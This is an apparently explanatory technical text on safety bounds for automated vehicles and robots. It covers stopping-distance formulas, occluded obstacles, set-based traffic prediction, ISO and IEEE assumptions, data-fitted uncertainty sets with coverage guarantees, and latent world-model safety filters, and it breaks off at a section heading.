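A car can only brake for what it sees, so the distance it can see limits its speed. If an obstacle may be standing just out of view, the car must be able to stop within the visible distance D:

vρ + v² / 2b ≤ D

With 30 metres visible, a response time of one second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, this becomes v + v²/8 ≤ 30. The largest speed that satisfies it is 12 metres per second, or 43 km/h. The car travels 12 metres while responding and 18 while braking.

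The cap holds only if the hidden obstacle is stationary. If the obstacle may be approaching at speed w, it can travel w(ρ + v/b) before the car stops, so D must cover that distance as well as the car's own stopping distance. On a single-track lane with another car approaching at 12 metres per second without braking, the cap falls from 12 to 4 metres per second. Keeping to this lower cap ensures only that the automated car has stopped by the time the other one reaches it. If both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally, each must stop within half the visible distance, and the cap is 7.7 metres per second.

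Without an upper limit on w, no speed is safe. A vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second would cover the whole 30 metres during the response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same point about a junction with a building on the corner, where a hidden car could always be travelling fast enough to make pulling out dangerous, however it is done. They therefore assume a maximum speed for hidden vehicles, which depends on the place and on who has priority.

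Movement from the side is harder still. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van at 2 metres per second, a metre from the car's path, is in the way after half a second. A car travelling at 12 metres per second covers 6 metres in that time and has not begun to brake, and a clear view of 30 metres along the road doesn't help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a child behind a parked car, and they let the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not jump out. Cars could not pass parked vans without some assumption of this sort, but it excludes a well-known danger of residential streets from the guarantee.

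Other researchers use sets to account for obstacles the car cannot see. An early example, *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), encloses the unknown positions and speeds of possible hidden obstacles in intervals and computes where they could go. At three simulated junctions, a planner that avoided all these regions had no collisions and still made reasonable progress.

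Memory can make such sets smaller. Suppose a car's camera recorded 40 metres of empty road in a side street two seconds ago, and a building now blocks the view. If nobody there drives faster than 16.7 metres per second, a vehicle can have covered only 33 metres, so the last 7 before the corner must still be empty. A method that uses only the current blind area would still allow for a car there. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) keeps a hidden state only if some possible history leads to it without contradicting earlier camera frames. This reduces caution without assuming that people will behave any better, though it relies on the earlier frames being right.

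### Traffic as a collection of sets

RSS gives a separate formula for each kind of encounter. Set-based prediction instead computes the regions that other road users could occupy, and the planner looks for a path that avoids them all. Althoff and Magdici developed it in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* because a collision probability cannot prove that a manoeuvre is collision-free.

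The version by Koschi and Althoff uses several crude models of the same vehicle. One includes only the friction limit and gives the disc described above. Another keeps the vehicle on the road and within 1.2 times the speed limit, and reduces its acceleration at higher speeds because engines have limited power. A third excludes the area inside the tightest circle the vehicle can turn. Each model gives a set that contains every acceptable movement, so the intersection of the sets does too, and it is much smaller than any one of them. If the designers forget a traffic rule, the set is only larger than necessary.

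To account for hidden traffic, the program places a "phantom" road user wherever a lane, cycle path or footway crosses the edge of the car's view, and assumes it could be moving at any permitted speed. At one simulated junction in Munich, this produced three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles.

As in the pedestrian model, the program relaxes a limit for any road user the car sees breaking it. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the software tool for this method, does the same. By the time the car sees the violation, there may no longer be a safe path. For such cases, Koschi and Althoff suggest a mode that makes the crash less severe.

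They tried the method on public roads in March 2019, on four drives along a 17-kilometre route near Munich. The program predicted traffic three seconds ahead in 29,818 planning steps, and a planner found collision-free paths in all but a few situations. In one of these, the map did not record that the car had right of way, so the program allowed for an oncoming vehicle turning across the car's path.

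The test shows that sets of this kind leave enough room for ordinary driving and that a computer can produce them fast enough, at about ten milliseconds per cycle for a two-second horizon. It is weaker evidence of safety. The authorities had not approved automated driving, so the planner ran afterwards on recorded data and never steered the car. The experiment also assumed a clear view over a rectangle of 100 by 60 metres, so it did not account for people hidden behind obstacles such as parked vans.

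The drives also show how often people exceeded the assumed limits. The program had to raise the acceleration limit in only 0.03 per cent of cases for motor vehicles, but in 6.9 per cent for pedestrians. It also had to raise the pedestrian speed limit of 2 metres per second in 5.8 per cent of cases. Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations to measurement error and gaps in the map, and some of the readings look impossible. One pedestrian apparently accelerated at almost 7 metres per second squared, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues quote an estimate of 3.09 for the sprinter Usain Bolt.

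Koschi and Althoff consider their default limits reasonable because the average violation was only slightly above the limit. That is fair for motor vehicles. For pedestrians, however, the measured accelerations that led to an adjustment averaged about 1.7 metres per second squared, against a default of 1.0, and many people can accelerate that fast.

### People and robots

Factories have used a similar calculation for years. A robot that shares its space with people may keep moving as long as it can stop before anyone reaches it. The current rules are in ISO 10218-2, a standard for industrial robot installations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) revised it to include most of ISO/TS 15066, an older specification for robots working alongside people. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the formulas for the separation distance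 moved from that specification into Annex L of the new standard, which is binding.

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) lists what goes into the distance under the older specification: the person's speed towards the robot (h), the robot's speed towards the person (v), its reaction time (T), its deceleration (d) and an allowance for errors in detecting the person (C). In its simplest form the requirement is

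distance ≥ h(T + v/d) + vT + v²/2d + C

The first term is the distance the person covers before the robot stops, and the next two are the distance the robot covers. A robot arm might move at 1 metre per second, react in 0.1 seconds, slow at 2 metres per second squared and have a detection allowance of 0.1 metres. If the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the distance is 1.41 metres, of which the person's walking accounts for 0.96 metres. If the person jogs at 4 metres per second, the distance is 2.85 metres.

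The figure of 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safety equipment, which ISO 10218-2 cites. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), ISO 13855 uses 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2 m/s for a reaching hand. People can run faster than that, but the figure makes sense for ISO 10218-2 because that standard covers workplaces that keep the public out and whose operators are working adults. An employer can forbid running and send away anyone who does it, but pedestrians near a car are not under that kind of control.

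A humanoid robot's own motion also complicates the calculation. *Toward Certified Functional Safety* examines a humanoid behind a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when someone breaks it. The robot's stopping time depends on its balance and on where it is in its stride, so the designers have to use the longest time they measured. The robot can also walk towards the curtain, which adds its speed to the person's. The paper therefore presents the resulting distance as bounded rather than certified.

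Some planners relax these assumptions by using measurements or learned behaviour. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a person's measured acceleration. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) presents a method that learns how a particular road user behaves.

### Who supplies the numbers

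The nearest thing to an agreed list of assumptions for road traffic is IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE on what automated cars should assume about other road users. An overview from shortly before the standard's publication (IEEE, 2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The overview covers seven common situations, including following another vehicle, meeting a pedestrian who may be crossing against the signal, and approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each, it names the quantities developers must bound.

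When a car follows another vehicle, for example, its developer must assume a maximum braking rate for the vehicle in front. The standard requires developers to consider this limit, but the overview gives only a symbol for it, not a number. At the time, IEEE knew of only two numerical precedents in regulation. One, a German rule, lets an automated car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. In the motorway example, raising the assumed maximum from 8 to 10 increases the gap from 111 to 123 metres.

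Two later documents build on the standard. According to the IEEE working group, the 2025 amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, has almost the same scope as the original. It defines a minimum set of assumptions for a set of scenarios and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. IEEE 3321-2024, which IEEE (2025) published in April 2025, is a recommended practice, so unlike the standard, it gives recommendations rather than requirements. It describes how to pick the scenarios that apply, how to find values for the assumptions and update them as a situation develops, and how to check the values against performance targets, which the developer must choose.

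Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to find numbers for the bounds that the standard leaves as symbols. They used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, showing 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A program searched the recordings for four of the standard's situations, and they set the bound for each quantity to the largest value it found.

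In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was 2.01 metres per second squared. This is plausible for a quiet campus, where probably nobody had to make an emergency stop during those three hours. As a safety bound it would be dangerous. At 50 km/h, with the rear car's limits from the motorway example, a front car that brakes at 8 requires a gap of 39 metres. One that never brakes harder than 2.01 requires only 9. A developer who put 2.01 into the RSS formula would get about 3 metres, which is too short even on its own assumptions. The formula presupposes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one. When it doesn't, the cars are closest while both are still moving. (Koschi and Althoff have a separate formula for this case.)

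Other values in the study are too high. The fastest pedestrian crossing the road moved at 8.2 metres per second and accelerated at up to 6.5 metres per second squared, twice the estimate for Bolt, so the tracking or the labelling is probably wrong. Some pedestrian bounds rest on two or three cases, which Certad and colleagues acknowledge may be too few. Their numbers seem fine for setting up test scenarios, one of the uses they propose, but the largest value in a short recording depends mostly on what happened that day.

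None of the three IEEE documents makes the whole system safe, and the standard and its amendment explicitly leave errors of perception and prediction out of scope. Those errors directly affect the margin. If the front car in the motorway example is moving at 27 metres per second when the sensors report 30, the required gap is 11 metres longer than the car calculates. If the sensors miss the front car, the car cannot compute a gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem and rely on independent sensor systems that are unlikely to fail together.

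### What physics leaves open

Physics is most useful when it sets an upper limit. Friction limits how hard tyres can push a car, and engine power is limited too. Even so, the exact number is partly a choice. Koschi and Althoff attribute their acceleration limit of 8 metres per second squared to friction, while the German rule allows for 10.

But the safety formulas also need minimum levels of performance. The rear car must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more, and it must respond within one second. No law of physics guarantees that a car has good tyres or that its computer responds in time. Data from ordinary driving doesn't supply a usable minimum either. The lowest braking Certad and colleagues found for following vehicles was 0.0001 metres per second squared, which describes a driver who was barely slowing down and doesn't indicate how hard that driver would brake in an emergency.

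Road conditions can greatly lower the floor. On ice, a car may be able to brake or accelerate at only about 1 metre per second squared. If the rear car is on ice and the front car is on dry tarmac and brakes at 8, the gap needed at 30 metres per second is about 455 metres. A downhill slope of five per cent takes roughly half a metre per second squared from both cars' braking, which lengthens the gap from 111 metres to 127. A heavy load can also reduce the braking of a robot arm or a truck with worn brakes. Engineers can measure a particular machine's stopping distance, but the measurement may not hold when road conditions change.

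*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) examines this problem for RSS. Driving conditions vary so widely that a single set of limits either fails on the worst roads or makes the car far too cautious on the others. The paper divides the conditions into many small domains, each with its own limits. The uncertainty is then whether the car has picked the right domain. For example, a car on a dry road in January may reach a patch of ice while still using the limits for dry roads, and the formula cannot detect that mistake.

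Physics helps least in setting bounds on human conduct. Koschi and Althoff's table of limits gives "physical law and ISO 13855" as the source for maximum speeds. The default for pedestrians is 2 metres per second, which is the ISO 13855 figure for a reaching hand. The published pedestrian speeds listed in the IEEE overview include averages of 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second at crossings, 4.6 for a jaywalker, and a maximum of 12.4 for running, which is about Usain Bolt's top speed.

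The acceleration limit is also unsettled. Koschi and Althoff's default for pedestrians is 1.0 metres per second squared, but they used 2.0 for a test in a car park. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also use 2.0 in an example. A designer who wants a limit based only on the human body could take Bolt's 3.09. With that limit, the region around a woman waiting at the kerb would have a radius of 6.2 metres after two seconds, enough to reach across the near lane and most of the far one.

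## Bounds fitted to measurements

For many disturbances, such as the error of a supplier's hydraulic pump, no law of physics or industry standard gives a maximum, so engineers have to take it from measurements. Like Certad and colleagues' traffic study, *reachset-conformant identification* starts from recordings, but it fits the bounds so that a model's predicted sets contain every recorded trajectory. Under certain conditions, a theorem gives an upper limit on how often a new trajectory will fall outside those sets.

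### Assuming the error bound first

An older method, *set-membership estimation*, requires engineers to supply the limit on the disturbance themselves. Given that limit and the form of the model, it finds every model of that form that could have produced the data. The 2025 survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* traces the approach to a 1979 paper.

Suppose the engineers in the earlier water tank example do not know what share of a deviation remains after a minute. Their model is x(k+1) = a·x(k) + w(k), with a unknown. They see the deviation fall from 4.0 to 3.3 centimetres in one minute and rise from 3.0 to 3.1 in another. The limit they assume for w determines which values of a are consistent with both observations.

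| Assumed limit on w | Values of a consistent with both observations |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | None |
| 0.4 | 0.90 to 0.925 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.37 to 1.33 |

Lützow and Althoff describe the problems at both ends of this table. If the limit is too large, so is the set of possible models, which here includes values of a above 1 that would make the level diverge from its target. If the limit is too small, there may be no model left, but then the engineers at least know that something is wrong. The row for 0.4 is more worrying. If a is really 0.88 and w reached 0.46 in the second observation, the method returns a narrow interval that does not contain the true value, and gives no warning.

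Recent theory makes the method more precise but mostly keeps this requirement. For linear systems with a known limit, *Learning the Uncertainty Sets for Control Dynamics via Set Membership* (2023) proves that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of observations. The set shrinks faster if disturbances often come close to the limit. *Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Non-asymptotic Guarantees* (2024) gives a similar result for some nonlinear systems and also assumes a tight limit. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) needs no limit, but its set contains the true parameters only "with high probability".

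### Finding the smallest set

In reachset-conformant identification, the limit on the disturbance is a result of the fit. Lützow and colleagues start with a nominal model, which may come from physics or from an ordinary fit to data. They then add uncertainty variables wherever the model may be wrong, such as in a coefficient, the starting state or a sensor reading. Finally, a computer looks for the smallest set of values for these variables that makes the model consistent with every measurement. If y(m,k) is the measurement in test m at step k, and Y(m,k) is the set the model predicts for it, the problem is

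minimise the total size of the sets Y(m,k)

subject to y(m,k) ∈ Y(m,k) for every test m and every step k

Solving this exactly is intractable, so the researchers fix the shape of the uncertainty set in advance. In the simplest case, each variable wᵢ may lie anywhere between −αᵢ and αᵢ, and only the limits αᵢ are unknown. The researchers also approximate the model's response to small disturbances as linear, so the gap between a measurement and the nominal prediction is a sum of disturbances, each multiplied by a known coefficient.

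Both parts of the problem are now linear. The width of a predicted set is a weighted sum of the limits αᵢ. A measurement lies inside the set if some disturbances within those limits add up to the observed gap, and this condition can be written as linear equations and inequalities. The problem is therefore a *linear program*, a standard type of optimisation that computers can do quickly even with thousands of variables.

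The tank example needs only two unknowns. Suppose a is 0.9 and every test starts exactly on target. The readings furthest from the target are 0.8 centimetres away after one minute and 2.4 after ten. If only the valve can be wrong, by up to α, the model's set extends α from the target after one minute and 6.5α after ten. To include the one-minute reading, α must be at least 0.8, and with α set to 0.8, the model implies that the level could eventually drift 8 centimetres from the target.

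Suppose the sensor may also be wrong by up to β. The conditions become α + β ≥ 0.8 and 6.5α + β ≥ 2.4. The smallest sets over the ten minutes come from α = 0.29 and β = 0.51. With these limits, the readings stay within 3.4 centimetres of the target and the true level stays within 2.9 centimetres.

The same data produced two very different margins, and the fit doesn't show which explanation is true. If the valve really let in 0.8 centimetres too much in that first minute, it could do so every minute, and the second model's margin would be dangerously small. Misplaced uncertainty can also make sets too large. In simulations of four systems, Lützow and Althoff found that models with only added errors had sets 1.88 times as large, on average, as models with the uncertainty in the right places.

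### Matching whole trajectories

Under reachset conformance, a model may match each measurement in a recording using a different sequence of disturbances, even if those sequences contradict each other. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) give the example of a pendulum that a single disturbance moves from rest to an angle of either a or −a, where it remains one step later. The reachable set at both steps contains a and −a, so a recording that jumps from a to −a would pass the check, although the model cannot produce that jump.

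*Trace conformance* rules this out by requiring a single sequence of disturbances to reproduce the whole series of outputs. *Simulation conformance* also requires the model to reproduce the system's internal states, which engineers must then be able to measure. A trace-conformant model is enough for requirements about the order in which outputs occur, such as the earlier rule that a level must not stay above a line for ten minutes in a row.

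All three relations lead to linear programs that differ only in their constraints. The program for trace conformance is smaller than the one for reachset conformance because it needs only one sequence of disturbances per test, rather than a separate one for each time step. For a pendulum test of ten steps, it has 32 auxiliary variables instead of 185. With 100 tests of 50 steps, the fit took 1.4 seconds for trace conformance and 15 seconds for reachset conformance.

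Each model was then fitted to 200 simulated tests and checked against 100 new ones, and this was repeated 50 times. The reachset-conformant pendulum model contained 99 per cent of the new trajectories step by step but could not reproduce any of them as a whole. The trace-conformant model reproduced 98 per cent. For a simulated drone, trace conformance made the sets one per cent larger, while simulation conformance made them 67 per cent larger. On this evidence, trace conformance seems worth having even when a specification doesn't need it.

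However, a set that contains the data under the linearised model may not contain it under the original one, so the researchers add a correction to the uncertainty. When disturbances were large, the correction raised the simulation-conformant drone model's coverage of new tests from 70 per cent to about 96 per cent, but made the sets up to 30 per cent larger. The correction failed for some models of an industrial robot, because friction changes so abruptly near zero speed that the computed error bound grew without limit.

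### How much a number of tests can guarantee

A model that contains every recorded trajectory may still miss the next one. *Coverage* is the probability that a new trajectory falls inside the predicted sets at every step. Lützow and colleagues prove that, for a model with p parameters fitted to n tests,

expected coverage ≥ 1 − p/(n + 1)

With 10 parameters and 999 tests, this gives 1 − 10/1000, or 99 per cent. With 10 parameters and six tests, it gives 1 − 10/7, which is negative, so there is no guarantee.

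The formula follows from fitting the model to the n old tests and the new one together. In a linear program with p unknowns, at most p tests determine the answer, just as two readings fixed α and β for the tank, and removing any other test changes nothing. The new trajectory can therefore fall outside the original model only if it is one of the tests that determine the joint fit. If it is no more likely than any other test to be one of them, the chance that it falls outside is at most p/(n + 1). The proof also needs a unique solution, and the tests used to measure the size of the sets must be independent of the tests the sets have to contain.

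Statisticians call tests *exchangeable* if reordering them would not change the joint probabilities of their results. Independent tests under the same conditions are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, although each card changes the odds for the next. Tests on a brake pad that wears noticeably are not exchangeable, because the wear makes later results differ systematically from earlier ones.

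The result comes from scenario theory, which studies optimisation problems built from random samples. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues, 2025) used the theory for ordinary predictions, and the newer proof extends this to whole trajectories by treating each one as a single long output. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) connects the theory to conformal prediction, a statistical method that can also put bounds around the predictions of neural networks.

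The word "expected" matters. It refers to an average over all the data sets the engineers might have collected, but they have only one, and it may be an unlucky one. Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction*, argue that safety-critical uses need a guarantee that holds with high confidence for the data at hand. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff give one for fitted models:

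P(coverage ≥ 1 − ε) ≥ 1 − Σ C(n,i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summing from i = 0 to p − 1

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i tests from n. For 10 parameters and 999 tests, the formula gives only about 54 per cent confidence that coverage is at least 99 per cent, but 99.5 per cent confidence that it is at least 98 per cent. The formula also requires independent tests, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

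Simulations, where the conditions hold by design, support the theory. The researchers fitted 2,400 pendulum models and computed a coverage level that each should reach with 99 per cent confidence. Five fell short, and up to 24 could have done so without contradicting the theorem.

Lützow and Althoff fitted 16 limits to 84 short recordings of EDGAR, an automated research vehicle, and checked the model on 304 longer ones. The predicted sets contained 98.9 per cent of the new measurements, missing roughly 33 of 3,040. But coverage is the share of whole trajectories that stay inside the predicted sets. If each miss came from a different recording, the vehicle left those sets in 11 per cent of the recordings. That would still be compatible with the formula, which gives coverage of 1 − 16/85, or 81 per cent, for new recordings of the original length.

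The researchers had to make the uncertainty sets three times as large to contain every measurement, and they attributed the increase to outliers. Removing outliers before the fit gives smaller sets but weakens the guarantee. Lützow, Garatti and colleagues remove them in rounds. Each round drops p tests, including those that determine the fit, and after r rounds the bound falls to 1 − p(r + 1)/(n + 1). With p = 10 parameters and n = 999 tests, one round lowers the guarantee from 99 to 98 per cent. Engineers should also be slow to drop a test just because it looks odd, since it may record the rare event that matters.

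### Probability returns through the tests

A verifier uses a set fitted to data like any other, but the set is guaranteed to cover only a percentage of the trajectories that arise in the same way as the tests. If W instead comes from a physical limit, it holds for every trajectory that respects the limit, however rare.

The choice of tests therefore determines the probability distribution to which the guarantee applies. Suppose engineers fit 10 parameters to 999 braking tests, none of them on ice. The figure of 99 per cent is correct for further tests from the same programme. If a customer drives on ice one day in five and the model misses every icy trajectory, it may cover only about 79 per cent of that customer's trips. Engineers could not detect this from the calculation. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff list changed operating conditions among the limitations of their method. They also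 note that if engineers design tests to push a system hard, the guarantee applies to such tests and not to normal operation.

Rare events are a problem even when tests are representative. With 10 parameters, bringing the expected rate of misses down to aviation's one in a billion would take ten billion tests. Fitted bounds work much better for errors that occur in every run, such as sensor noise or inaccuracies in a simplified pump model, than for faults that almost never occur.

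### Eight stops on a test bench

Lützow and colleagues tried the method on a car brake. After a delay of 0.14 seconds, a hydraulic unit builds up the pressure that the controller commands, and a caliper presses the pads against the disk. The braking torque depends on the pressure and on friction, which varies with temperature and the state of the surface. Each test started with a run-in of 20 moderate brakings, followed by one hard braking from 100 km/h at a constant commanded pressure of 54 bar. The researchers recorded 1.5 seconds of the hard braking.

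| Test | Run-in temperature | Run-in surface | Temperature at start of hard braking | Surface during hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Below 200°C | Dry | 25–50°C | Dry |
| T2 | Below 400°C | Dry | 25–50°C | Dry |
| T3 | Below 400°C | Dry | 50–100°C | Dry |
| T4 | Above 200°C | Dry | 0–25°C | Dry |
| T5 | Above 400°C | Dry | 25–50°C | Dry |
| T6 | Below 200°C | Wet | 50–100°C | Dry |
| T7 | Below 200°C | Dry | 0–25°C | Wet |
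| T8 | Below 200°C | Dry, corroded | 100°C or above | Dry |

The conventional approach would be to fit a separate single-trajectory model to each condition. Even the coarse categories in this table allow 96 combinations, each of which would need its own data, fit and validation. When the researchers fitted a separate model to each of the eight tests, the mean-square errors ranged from 0.010 to 0.023 for pressure and from 0.003 to 0.008 for torque. A single model fitted to T3–T8 together had errors of 0.175 for pressure and 0.020 for torque, about ten times and four times the averages of the separate fits to those six tests. No single trajectory therefore describes all the conditions well.

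For the set-valued model, they added an uncertainty variable to each of six coefficients and fitted the limits to T3–T8. Three limits were above zero: 1.30 for how strongly the pressure responds to the command, 0.63 for the pressure reading and 0.27 for the torque reading. The sets contained every measurement from those six tests, as the fit requires, and also every measurement from T1 and T2, which the fit did not use.

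The result is encouraging, but the test was mild. T1 and T2 were dry stops from moderate temperatures, while the tests used for fitting included the wet, corroded and hottest cases. In the single-trajectory models for T1 and T2, five of the six coefficients lie within the range found for T3–T8, and the sixth is barely outside it. The check shows that the model can interpolate. Leaving out the wet stop or the corroded disk would have shown more about how it performs under a new condition.

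With six limits and six tests, the formula guarantees expected coverage of only 1 − 6/7, or 14 per cent. Even that is generous, because the researchers fitted the nominal model to the same six tests, although they describe the method as needing separate data. Guaranteeing 99 per cent with six limits would take 599 tests.

The paper states that eight tests are enough to demonstrate the workflow, but that useful guarantees would need considerably more tests, over a wider range of conditions and with different braking commands. All eight tests used the same command, so the data does not cover a driver who brakes gently or pumps the pedal.

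### After a design change

The researchers then changed the software to make the pressure controller react twice as strongly to errors, and recorded one more stop, T9. Pressure built up faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the old model's sets did not fully contain it, so a safety argument based on that model would no longer have been valid.

To update the model, engineers keep its equations and refit only the uncertainty set. The new set W′ must make the model consistent with the new data and must also contain a scaled copy of the old set:

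W′ ⊇ λW, with λ between 0 and 1

Engineers set the factor λ according to how far they trust the old data. If the system has not changed and they have only collected more measurements, they set λ to 1, and the new model covers both the old and the new trajectories. Setting it to 0 discards the old data. The researchers chose 0.99 for T9 so that a single test would not outweigh all the earlier data. At that value, a limit larger than needed to cover the new data can shrink by only one per cent per update, so it would take 69 updates to halve.

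The limit on the pressure response rose from 1.30 to 1.71, and the limit on the torque reading from 0.27 to 0.73. The torque limit almost tripled, which is odd because the change was to the pressure controller. As with the tank's sensor, the fit widens the limits as little as possible to contain the data, so the limits are not a diagnosis of what went wrong.

The updated sets necessarily contain all of T9, so T9 can't test them, and the researchers recorded no second stop with the new software. The old tests can't be used instead because they are not exchangeable with runs of the changed system. The formula gives no guarantee with only one relevant test and six limits.

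Sometimes engineers must assess a change before they have any data from the new design. Lützow and colleagues suggest enlarging the old uncertainty set by a margin based on engineering judgement, then repeating the safety check. This gives a quick, cautious answer, but they state that it has no statistical guarantee until enough new measurements are available.

### Joining models of separate parts

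Large systems consist of parts from different teams and suppliers. A product with five parts and four variants of each has 1,024 possible versions, but engineers only have to model the 20 part variants. Lützow and colleagues prove that if the model of each part is reachset conformant, the model made by connecting them is too. This holds for parts connected in series, in parallel or in feedback loops, and therefore for any combination of these.

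Suppose two parts are connected in series and each has a conformant model. The first model's output set contains the first part's real output, which is also the second part's input. The second model therefore receives a set that includes the real input, so its output set contains the second part's real output. The same argument applies to feedback, one time step at a time, provided that an output affects the input only from the next step onwards.

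The coverage guarantee also holds for the joined model. The joined model can miss a trajectory only if at least one part's model misses it, so the probability of a miss is at most the sum of the probabilities for the parts, even if the parts tend to fail together. If every part has n tests, the formula applies with p as the total number of fitted parameters, as it does for one large model.

In the brake study, for example, the researchers pretended to know nothing about the inside of the hydraulic unit and trained a neural network with 16 hidden neurons to predict the next pressure from recent pressures and commands. They added 18 uncertainty variables and fitted their limits to all eight tests. Only two limits were above zero, one at a hidden neuron and one on the pressure reading. The sets contained all the pressure measurements but were wider than those from the physics-based model.

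They also fitted a separate friction model, with three uncertainty variables, that predicts torque from measured pressure. They then connected the two models to predict torque from the commanded pressure, and the combined model's sets contained all eight torque recordings without further fitting. On its own, the friction model has a guaranteed expected coverage of 1 − 3/9, or 67 per cent. The combined model has no coverage guarantee because it has 21 limits and only eight tests.

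Its sets were wider than those of both the friction model with measured pressures and the original model, which fitted pressure and friction together. Fitting the parts separately loses any link between them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the friction coefficient falls steadily from 0.32 to 0.28 as the pressure rises from 50 to 58. Their product, which determines the torque, then stays between 16.0 and 16.3. A joined model that doesn't include this link must allow anything from 14.0 to 18.6, so a controller that relies on it needs a larger safety margin.

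The coverage result for joined models requires the tests of each part to be exchangeable with what that part will experience inside the finished system. A supplier who tests a hydraulic unit with its own choice of commands meets this condition only if those commands resemble the ones the car's controller will send. Engineers can model the parts before the system exists, but to rely on the guarantee they must already know a good deal about how the system will use them.

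## Learned world models and unfamiliar situations

Engineers who model a brake know that pressure and torque matter, but a robot that works from camera images doesn't start with a list of relevant variables. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, and nobody can write down a rule for how they change. Neural networks can instead learn a model from recordings, but the recordings then determine which futures the model can predict.

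### Predicting in a latent state

A neural world model first compresses the image. A network called the *encoder* turns it into a much shorter list of numbers, the *latent state* z. For a simulated car, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use 544 numbers. A second network f predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action u:

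ẑ(k+1) = f(z(k), u(k))

When the next image arrives, the encoder combines it with this prediction to get the corrected state z(k+1). To look further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back into f without any new images, producing a sequence called a *rollout*.

Training adjusts the networks to reduce their average error over all the recorded frames. Some models measure this error by turning the latent state back into an image and comparing it with the recording. Others only compare the predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces a step later. In both cases, common frames dominate the average. Suppose 5 frames in 1,000 show a tower of blocks starting to fall, and the model's error is 10 on each of those frames and 1 on each of the rest. Reducing the error on the five frames to 1 would lower the total by 45, from 1,045 to 1,000, while reducing the error on the other 995 frames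 by 5 per cent would lower it by about 50.

An encoder can even discard information about a hazard that is visible in the image. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trained a world model on a ball moving through a simulated maze with a block in it. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. A safety check that used the model's latent state gave the same result for both scenes in every pair, rejecting the push in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. A second check, with a separate encoder that had learned only from safe and unsafe labels, got both scenes right in 86 per cent of the pairs, which showed that the images did contain the information.

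Errors also accumulate over a rollout. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied the type of model behind Dreamer, a widely used learning system, on four simulated control tasks. They compared 50-step rollouts with what the simulator did under the same actions. The predicted body positions diverged from the true ones even when the rollout began in a familiar state, and the predicted rewards were systematically too high. Based on evidence they describe as qualitative, the researchers suggest that rollouts drift towards situations common in the training data, which in these tasks seem to be mostly successful ones.

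In an extreme example from Seo and colleagues, the recordings never showed a car entering a certain forbidden zone. When the model simulated a car driving into the zone, the car vanished from it and reappeared somewhere safe. A planner that relied on this prediction would treat the zone as harmless.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

Seo and colleagues developed UNISafe to keep robots out of situations where the world model's predictions are unreliable. It extends an earlier filter, LatentSafe, which uses a classifier ℓ(z) that is negative when a latent state looks like a failure. LatentSafe can only avoid failures that the world model predicts.

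UNISafe also measures how far several networks disagree. Five of them (ten for the simulated car) start from different random values and learn to predict the next latent state from the same recordings. Each network outputs a probability distribution. The disagreement d compares the spread H of the pooled predictions with the average spread of the individual ones:

d = H(pooled prediction) − average H(single prediction)

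If all the networks predict the same wide range, d is zero. The outcome may be random, but the networks have learned how random it is. If each network predicts a different narrow range, d is large, which suggests that the recordings contained few examples similar to this state and action.

The next step is to choose a threshold ε and count any transition with d above it as a failure, whatever the classifier's output. The two kinds of failure go into one margin, where c is a positive constant:

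m = min{ℓ(z), c(ε − d)}

Finally, the method computes the region from which the robot can avoid both kinds. As in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, this region consists of the states with a positive value V. Apart from a discount factor that helps the computation converge, the rule for V is

V(now) = min{m(now), highest V(next) that any action can achieve}

Computing V on a grid is impossible with hundreds of latent variables, so a reinforcement learning program estimates it by trial and error inside the model's rollouts. While the robot works, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and substitutes a safer action if V would be too low.

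However, UNISafe has no opposing player that chooses the worst disturbance. It relies on the model's predictions wherever disagreement is low, so it is not a set-valued model. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that it optimises for expected safety violations rather than the worst case.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

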